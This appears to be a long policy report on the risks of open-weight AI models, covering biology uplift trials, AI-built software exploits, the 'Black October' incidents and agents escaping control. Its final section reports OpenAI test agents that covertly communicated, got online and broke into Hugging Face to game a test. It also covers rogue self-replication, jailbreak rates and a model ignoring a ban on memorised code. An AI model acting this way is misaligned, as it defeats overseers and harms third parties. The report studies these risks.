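The fourth step needs a baseline, and the choice can decide the result. The same model might add a lot of risk compared with a search engine, less compared with a closed chatbot with imperfect safeguards, and none compared with an equally capable model that anyone can already download.

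Developers of open-weight models tend to use the last of these. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the models that August, noted that another open-weight model already scored at or near their level on most biology tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the biological risk of Beam, the company's first open-weight model, as "Limited", meaning no material change relative to comparable open-weight models.

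This choice is reasonable because withholding a model won't stop an attacker who can already download a similar one, such as Kimi K3. But increases in risk that each developer considers negligible can compound. If each new release raises an attacker's chance of success by 10%, then after 20 releases the chance is 6.7 times what it was at the start (1.1²⁰).

Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the internet alone or the models available on a particular date, would show that growth, but it would also attribute to the twentieth developer risk that the first 19 created. The moving baseline therefore suits a developer who wants to know whether holding back one model would reduce risk. A government writing rules for all developers needs the fixed baseline, because its rules can affect the whole series.

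Another option is to decide in advance which outcomes are unacceptable, whatever rivals have released. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) do this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. They argue that tests should trigger a warning at a lower level of capability before an open release than for a closed model, because the developer can't monitor or withdraw an open model after release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.ai, which has therefore endorsed a stricter standard for its own open releases than for competitors' closed models.

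### Trials with novices

AI models have done very well on written biology tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). But a high score doesn't show that a beginner could use the model's help, so researchers have compared people who have AI with people who have only the internet.

Most of the early trials were small or inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild benefit, which could have been due to chance. In 2025, a laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight people found no evidence that AI helped, and the results of another with ten people favoured AI,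 but the trial was too small to be conclusive.

A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

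The AI models often scored higher on their own than novices did with their help, so the novices weren't making full use of the models. The study's main weakness is that a group of just ten people answered six of the eight sets of problems.

The best evidence on practical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teacher. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally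 block dangerous requests switched off.

The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. One of these was cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy and uncontaminated.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| What forecasters had expected | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
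| Succeeded at cell culture, among people with near-full attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. This result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

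Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group also got further than the internet group at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. A modest benefit is thus more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for the AI models of that summer.

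The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory, combine the tasks into one continuous project or avoid detection. On the other hand, they could work only 20 hours a week and weren't allowed to study at home.

### Tacit knowledge or bad advice?

The usual explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes three kinds: judgement that experts could write down but usually haven't, physical skill gained through practice, and know-how spread across a team.

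Jia and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio think people overrate this barrier by lumping easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even without supervision, but takes years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic skills, and that many people have them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022.

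The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group taught themselves cell culture, which experts had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But hardly anyone completed the core tasks, and Aum Shinrikyo's biologists failed despite having years and plenty of money. If a real project depends on working out why something has gone wrong, basic skills aren't enough, and the important question is whether AI can supply the expert judgement. Its scores on troubleshooting tests suggest that it might.

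Bad advice may explain some of the failures too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the conversations and notebooks from one task, in which participants had to make a plan at a computer and then carry it out by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed the planning stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them had used a workable plan, and that the models had often given wrong advice. Twelve people completed the whole task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so the manual work may have been less of an obstacle than it first seemed.

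Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better with their hands. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift.

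Robots may also replace some manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI agents, an OpenAI model wrote a procedure for joining pieces of DNA and ran it successfully on a laboratory robot. An attacker would need access to such a robot, which is a real obstacle for most people.

People with some university biology may be a greater concern than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they could gain more from AI because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Righetti's estimates are consistent with this, since much of the added risk in his model comes from science and engineering graduates. A trial with such graduates and current models would therefore be more informative than another one with novices.

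### What open-weight models know and refuse

These trials all tested models as their developers had built them, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can change it. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to allow for this by training the model to be as dangerous as its researchers could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers rewarded the model for doing well on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web.

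The altered model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below the "High" danger level in its safety framework. The altered model might have increased biological capabilities slightly compared with other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This is a more demanding test than most, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But doing worse than o3 offers limited reassurance, because o3 could outperform most virologists on written questions. The test also measures the risk only at the time of release, and people can later retrain the same weights with better methods or connect them to better tools.

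Open-weight models have improved since then. In November 2026, Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 others on four tests written by specialists.

| What the test covers | Human experts | Beam | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology troubleshooting | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
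| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

On the last test, all 13 models, including the larger gpt-oss model from 2025, did better than the experts. Beam came first, but only one percentage point separated the top five. Beam therefore adds almost nothing compared with its rivals, as Reflection AI concludes. The same scores would have given a very different impression if Beam had been compared with the internet alone.

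The models differ much more in what they refuse. Reflection AI gave them 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should turn down. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss 61.3%, while none of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. Beam answered more than a third of the requests related to catastrophic harm. Stronger refusals caused little trouble for legitimate users in this test, as Beam still answered 97.2% of harmless questions. But refusals do little to stop an attacker who can remove them from a downloaded copy of the model.

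Reflection AI also ran a small trial with twenty people who had no scientific education. Each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a virus that once caused a pandemic. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and none did any laboratory work. An expert scored nine of the Beam plans and eight of the Kimi plans at zero. But one Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support such a firm conclusion, because it was very small and had no comparison group using only the internet. The typical result may also be the wrong one to look at, because when a million people have a model, the rare user who makes unusual progress matters more than the many who fail.

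### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers could remove dangerous biology from the text they train a model on, so that the model never learns it, instead of teaching the model to refuse questions about it. Someone who downloaded the weights would then have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which is harder than removing the refusals.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this idea by training several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its strongest filter used a list of blocked terms and removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9% from the final stage. The version that best resisted tampering combined this filter with two safeguards added after training.

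These results come from a small model. Beam is about 70 times larger, and Kimi K3 about 400 times. A larger model may be able to use related facts that the filter left in to work out what it removed. A model that knows nothing about a pathogen might still help a user who gives it the relevant scientific papers. Filtering can also remove material that vaccine researchers need, so a developer has to decide how much useful biology to give up.

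Filtering training data for specific harms hasn't become routine. Reflection AI describes removing duplicates, explicit content and personal data from Beam's training text, but leaves filters for specific harms to future models. Filtering a new model also doesn't hinder an attacker who can download an older, unfiltered one. It would help most if the leading developers adopted it before their models acquired dangerous knowledge that no freely available model yet had.

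### DNA screening and the speed of an epidemic

Even with help from an AI model, an attacker who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, which most people would have to buy. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening doesn't depend on controlling AI, and companies can improve it after a model's release by updating their software.

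Screening is only as effective as the least careful supplier makes it, though, and AI might help people evade it. Reflection AI used a test from *ABC-Bench* in which AI agents tried to disguise DNA sequences from screening software in a way that someone could later reverse. On average, Kimi K3 earned 46% of the available marks and Beam 28%, and Beam never refused. The results are more a reason for concern about the software than proof of a working method, because the agents faced only the screening tools supplied for the test, other AI models did the marking, and nobody ordered any DNA. A commercial supplier might have caught the disguised sequences or questioned the customer.

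If an attacker releases a contagious pathogen, defenders have to work faster than it spreads. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval. Better AI might not have shortened that by much, since scientists designed one of the vaccines within days, and trials and manufacturing took most of the remaining time.

Delay is dangerous because infections multiply. If cases double every week, one case becomes about 1,000 after ten weeks and about a million after 20. Real epidemics slow down as people avoid each other and gain immunity, but responding ten weeks late may still mean a vastly larger outbreak. This is the main reason biological misuse worries people more than most other kinds. Unlike a bomb or a poisoned reservoir, which harms the people near it, an epidemic can reach people on every continent before anyone knows an attack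 has taken place.

Defences such as stockpiled masks, cleaner indoor air and routine testing of sewage for unfamiliar viruses work against almost any airborne pathogen, but they have to be in place before an outbreak. The time available to prepare them is the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to seven months, as current estimates suggest, that is enough time to update screening software but far too little to refit a country's hospitals and schools.

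## Attack, defence and the spread of hacking ability

A few months' warning helps more against hackers than against an epidemic, because companies can repair software in days. Whether the warning is enough depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same technology. One measure of this balance is how much defenders must spend to offset each extra dollar attackers spend.

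Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, pointed out that whether attackers or defenders have the advantage can change as both sides invest more, even if neither outspends the other. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. When two armies are small, enlarging both helps the invader, who can strike wherever the border is unguarded. Once the armies are large enough, the defender can guard the whole border.

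For example, suppose a program has 20 security flaws. Attackers and defenders search independently, each side finds a share *q* of the flaws, and attackers can use only those that defenders missed. On average, attackers then have 20 × *q* × (1 − *q*) usable flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws that only attackers have found |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
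| 99% | 0.2 |

AI makes flaws easier to find, which moves both sides down the table. If each side now finds 10% of the flaws, attackers will do better at first and then worse. Nobody knows where real software falls in the table, but the security engineer who writes as ekr (2026) argued in a July working draft that the situation favours attackers and may continue to for some time.

The table assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find, immediately and on every computer. If each repair reaches only 90% of computers, defenders who find all 20 flaws still leave an average of two open on each computer. So the better both sides become at searching, the more the outcome depends on how quickly repairs spread.

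### Why a published repair helps attackers

Searching software for flaws can show a developer what to repair as well as show an attacker what to exploit, whereas working out how to make a biological virus doesn't produce a vaccine. The software developer can also copy the repair to every user at almost no cost, and attackers can't use the flaw against anyone who has installed the repair.

But the repair also reveals the flaw. Attackers can find it by comparing the old and new versions of the program, then attack people who haven't updated. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the period before users have the repair the "patch gap".

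Working out how to exploit a flaw after its fix was published used to be slow and require rare expertise, which gave users time to update. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix that would have stopped it. In 2020, the security company Mandiant studied 25 such flaws and found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

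Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much AI shortens that time. They gave several Claude models 18 published fixes to the Firefox web browser and asked for working exploits, programs that use a flaw to do something the software is supposed to prevent. Claude Mythos Preview built eight, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, built two. Mythos Preview built its first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, whereas the median fix had taken 19 days to reach Firefox's users.

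The Firefox test was easier than a real attack because the models attacked one component of the browser without the protections around it. A second test used 21 patches to the closed-source core of Windows. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. No other model produced any such exploit. Microsoft's automatic update service for companies typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices, and doesn't force them to restart until day 11.

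An attacker would still have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But the results removed the main reason to think users had weeks to update. When Anthropic published them in June 2026, only a restricted group could use Mythos Preview. The important question for proliferation was how soon a model that anyone could download would do the same.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

The first serious candidate was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model has 320 billion parameters and a licence that allows almost any use. It is roughly a ninth the size of Kimi K3, so more people can afford the hardware to run it.

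Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September. The model built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to the hosting company Donweb's blog post *GLM-5.3*. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Both models failed in most attempts, but an attacker needs only one success and can pay for many tries.

Fasano and colleagues, who carried out Anthropic's analysis, also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increases the abilities available to malicious hackers, though they accept that defenders can benefit too.

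Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers or governments come to see open-weight rivals as dangerous. But two other assessments support its conclusion about GLM-5.3's ability. The US government's CAISI published an assessment on 17 September that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

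GLM-5.3 was further behind in Z.ai's own figures. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a separate timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247. These results are consistent with Anthropic's because Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 was close to the best closed model of April but well short of the best of August.

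GLM-5.3 seems to be better at finding security flaws than at exploiting them. This is mildly good news, since defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them. Z.ai reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test based on real security problems, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

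Breaking into a real organisation takes more than one exploit. The security company Irregular therefore tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route into a network, move between machines and recover from failed attempts. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and it resembled the progress of closed models since GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

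Succeeding "at least once" shows that the model can complete such an attack, but not that an attacker could count on it. The model failed every attempt at ten of the 13 scenarios.

Irregular found a different problem in tests where GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. In roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, the model used code it had memorised in training. A model that has memorised the original program can identify what has changed without determining why the change is dangerous. High scores on such tests may therefore overstate how well it would do with unfamiliar software, such as a company's private code. Closed models also do this, so the problem affects comparisons between models less than absolute scores.

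GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. This matters for defence because a security team using the model has to give it access to important systems and rely on it to stay within limits.

### Six Firefox releases

Fixed tests don't show whether GLM-5.3 can break current, widely used software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI that comes closer to answering this. Mozilla publishes many of its fixes for Firefox before it ships them to the browser's 200 million users. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack.

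The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case it made a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The visitor didn't have to click on anything or grant permission. An attacker could use the same access to steal saved passwords and log in to some of the victim's accounts. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

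Each successful attack used about $1,000 of compute, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total. Much of that paid for preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the conditions an attacker would face. The total averages at least $17,000 for each of the six versions.

The better guide depends on the attacker. Someone starting from nothing would have to pay for some of the preparation, though perhaps less than Epoch did, since a criminal doesn't need to keep the experiment offline. Someone who already had a working set-up, or got one from another criminal, would pay only the $1,000. At that price, attacking a new version every week would cost about $52,000 a year. Neither figure includes the wages of the people at Epoch who designed the experiment, and a criminal may find their skill harder to get than the money.

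The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser, although Epoch again spent around $100,000 on compute. Ament and colleagues warn that this isn't strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model, such as the then-unreleased Kimi K3.1 Pro, might succeed. Still, the failure shows that two products with the same purpose can differ greatly in how much they cost to attack.

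In Epoch's attacks on the most recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw, because the flaw revealed by the repair wasn't enough to get past the browser's other protections. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Later attacks should therefore be harder, and the run of six successes may not continue.

None of the companies through which Epoch used the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work or objected to it. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but a criminal could make the same claim.

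Epoch's experiment shows that an attacker no longer needs a restricted model, or any company's permission, to exploit the patch gap in at least one major browser. This makes the Anthropic results less reassuring. But Ament and colleagues decline to say how open-weight models affect the overall balance between attack and defence. Their experiment measured only the attackers' side, and only up to the creation of a working exploit.

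### Lambert's argument

On 6 October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3 was released for anyone to download, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that no wave of serious attacks had followed. Such a wave might have been expected if the model is this capable. He repeated and reconsidered the argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

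In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos Preview, and Anthropic warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe effects on economies and national security. Lambert treated these warnings as predictions that events could test. GLM-5.3 had since reached about the same level, its weights were public, and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He concluded that even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but by speeding up existing trends rather than causing a sudden change.

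His prediction deserves credit for setting a date by which it could fail, since undated warnings are hard to learn from. But the evidence for it was thin, because attacks with privately run models are hard to trace. A month is also a short time, since spies try to stay hidden for much longer and even WannaCry appeared nearly two months after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited.

The comparison with April also leaves out the defenders' head start. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, trusted defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months and had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. If criminals had obtained Mythos Preview in April, many of those flaws would still have been open. September may have been quiet because of the head start, in which case it is a poor guide to what would have happened without one.

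Epoch AI notes a similar argument about GPT-5.5, which caused no catastrophe when it launched even though some people consider it equal to Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so its record is weak evidence about what would happen with a model that nobody monitors.

### Black October

Two weeks after Lambert's first article, so many serious flaws had come to light that people began to call the month "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight incidents from about a week. The worst was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The flaws let attackers run their own programs on other people's servers. By one estimate Silcock cites, they affected more than 70% of the internet. The sites exposed or disrupted included those of the Wikimedia Foundation, the British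 government and Japanese banks.

Two defensive security teams found these flaws separately, one at the company Calif and the other at Google's Wiz, and both used closed models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon). AI produced an exploit for one flaw that an audit had already found in 2024. PHP's developers had left it alone because they had more urgent work, couldn't agree on a repair and didn't see how anyone could exploit it.

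The developers planned to keep the flaws secret until a repair was ready on 22 October, but news of them leaked and the repair was released a day early. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video demonstrating the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing its own repairs six hours too soon. According to Silcock, attackers were already using the flaws when the official repair appeared.

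Later break-ins cast doubt on the argument that the alarm was exaggerated because AI-written exploits often depend on conditions that real servers don't meet. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls, devices meant to keep intruders out of a network, after attacking targets in four countries. At a European government body, attackers obtained scrambled passwords and the secret codes used for a second login step, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

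The full losses are unclear, partly because people have put unrelated events under the same label. *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes how a criminal group called n0n broke into a company that provides computer services to the shipping industry and used it to reach more than 40 port authorities and shipping firms. But n0n listed its victims on 12 October, more than a week before the PHP flaws became public. At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. Lambert points out that hackers have been stealing from such exchanges for years, so these losses are a poor measure of what AI has changed.

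The link to open-weight models is circumstantial. The attack on the European government body showed signs of AI agents, but the attackers could have run GLM-5.3 privately, used a closed model with a stolen key or used something else. Closed models found the PHP flaws, so PHP2Shell would probably have been discovered even if nobody had ever published a model's weights.

Open-weight models could still have made the consequences worse. Silcock writes that people now set AI models to work on any security patch that is announced, and suggests assuming that an exploit is circulating from then on. Epoch's experiment shows that a freely available model can do this kind of work. If so, defenders using closed models are producing a stream of patches, and open-weight models allow many more attackers to exploit each flaw before users install the patch.

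### Lambert's reconsideration

Lambert wrote on 30 October that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He regretted the word "fine", which he thought understated what was coming to anyone who hadn't expected turbulence. He now describes the industry as being forced into an expensive change in how it works with software, and he gives more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than disaster. He says the disruption so far has mostly affected organisations that run large digital products, though he accepts that this could change.

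He uses Epoch's Firefox attack to explain why exploits haven't led to more harm. The attacker has a web page that can steal files, but still has to get people to visit it and then do something with the stolen files before anyone suffers a loss.

This is true, but AI can help with those other steps too. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most cybercrime and that private AI agents could help attackers with many tasks at once. Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Claude only vague instructions and let it find exposed systems, write the attack code and collect the data. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but the article says Qwen 3.6, which is small enough to run locally, could now provide the same level of automation. The threshold Lambert had in mind may therefore be the wrong one for ordinary hacking, because models well below Mythos Preview are already good enough. Their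 effect would look like a gradual rise in routine crime rather than one attack that everyone notices.

The debate about the worst case is unresolved. Open-weight models as capable as April's best closed model haven't caused public infrastructure to collapse, which is evidence against the most alarming forecasts. But these models haven't been available for long and attackers are hard to detect, so there isn't enough evidence to show that the models have done little harm.

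### What defenders have gained

The same models have also found many flaws for defenders to repair. Mythos Preview was used to find more than 10,000, and Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 across 269 software projects, including 1,097 rated medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old, so attackers could have exploited them for decades, and repairing them removes that opportunity permanently.

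Z.ai's total averages about nine reports per project, and somebody has to check each one, write a repair and make sure that it breaks nothing else. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. When developers have more reports than time, flaws can go unrepaired, as the PHP flaw did after the 2024 audit. AI can help by producing a working exploit, which in that case would have settled the argument about whether the flaw mattered.

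Mozilla has responded by issuing small updates to Firefox roughly once a week instead of about once a month. If every repair went into the next update, a repair published just after an update would wait about 30 days under the old schedule and seven under the new one. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would then have five days to use it instead of 28. Five days is still long enough to attack many people, and users who didn't restart their browser would remain exposed for longer.

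Chrome has also moved to weekly updates. Ament and colleagues recommend going further by keeping repairs secret until they are ready to ship. This is harder for open-source software, whose developers work in public, and it may not protect closed-source code for long, since Mythos Preview could work out Windows flaws without seeing the source. Xiao and colleagues prefer to reduce the number of flaws by rewriting critical programs in languages that rule out common memory errors, and to add protections that block whole classes of attack. Rewriting takes years, but its benefits don't depend on how quickly users update.

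Firefox is close to the best case for a defender, because it downloads its own repairs and needs only a restart. Other systems take much longer to fix. Even the developers of Alpine Linux, an open-source operating system, installed the GitLab update they thought they needed on their server, but the underlying flaw remained in a separate component called Ruby. They learned this only after someone had tried to exploit it, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

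Medical devices and industrial machinery are in a worse position because many can install updates only during scheduled maintenance or when the manufacturer provides them, and some can't stop running. A browser company may reach the lower half of the table above, where better searching favours defenders, within a few years. But a hospital's ten-year-old scanner stays vulnerable to a flaw until the repair is installed, even if someone else has already found and fixed it, and in the meantime attackers can use the published repair to locate the flaw.

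## AI systems that no one can recall or switch off

AI systems can also cause harm that nobody intended. The main concern is AI agents, which are models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for days, until it finishes the task or someone stops it.

Agents can do serious damage without a malicious user in three ways. An operator may lose control of an agent, which then does things the operator never wanted. An operator may set an agent loose on purpose, perhaps as an experiment or in the belief that AI systems deserve freedom. Or many agents may interact badly even though each does what its own operator wants. Wide access makes all three more likely because it increases the number of operators, and freely available model weights make it harder to stop an agent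 that has escaped control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented loss of control happened at OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed. In July 2026, the company was testing the hacking ability of several models, including one it never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents, which should have worked separately and without internet access, found ways to communicate with each other and get online. They then broke into the model repository Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

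Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Most already had the answer the test asked for, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face without improving their score.

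OpenAI missed several warnings. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much it mattered. OpenAI also has monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they weren't running on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

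Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its investigators wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading closed models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The passwords and keys in the log never left the company.

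Supporters of wide access quickly cited the case. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, used the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

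The case is good evidence that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models and was still good enough for the investigation. A closed developer could have avoided the problem by vetting Hugging Face's investigators in advance, though the investigators would then have had to send the developer the stolen credentials. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

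The case also shows that keeping a model closed doesn't prevent a loss of control, even at a company with a large security staff. But it did make recovery much easier, because the agents depended on OpenAI's machines. The company could stop the test, quarantine the model's weights and read the agents' reasoning. It found that the instructions and software around its public products could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. If the weights had been public, anyone could have run the model without those protections, and nobody could have withdrawn it. OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability soon.

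### What an agent needs to survive on its own

OpenAI could end the incident because the agents had not moved to computers outside its control. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) writes that AI systems have now broken out of a test and broken into another company. He considers full escape hypothetical but perhaps near.

In 2024, METR analysed "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to agents doing this on a large scale. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI divide the necessary abilities into four: obtaining resources such as money, getting a copy of the model's weights, installing it on new compute, and keeping it running for a long time. Freely available weights make each of these easier.

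An agent that runs on an open-weight model can download its own weights from a public website to copy itself to another computer, while one that runs on a closed model has to steal its guarded weights first. The closed-model agent can also install an open-weight model as a substitute for itself, though the substitute will probably be less capable.

The agent then needs compute. The smaller open-weight models fit on a single chip, which an agent could rent or take over. In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) describes a prototype computer virus built by researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions. It runs open-weight models on the machines it infects, so those machines supply the compute for further attacks.

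An agent that rents its hardware needs an income. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a chip able to run a small model rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. An agent might earn that through freelance programming or fraud, and any surplus would pay for more copies. It is unclear whether current agents could do this reliably for months. An agent that relied on a closed model would also have to pay the developer for every request or use a stolen account.

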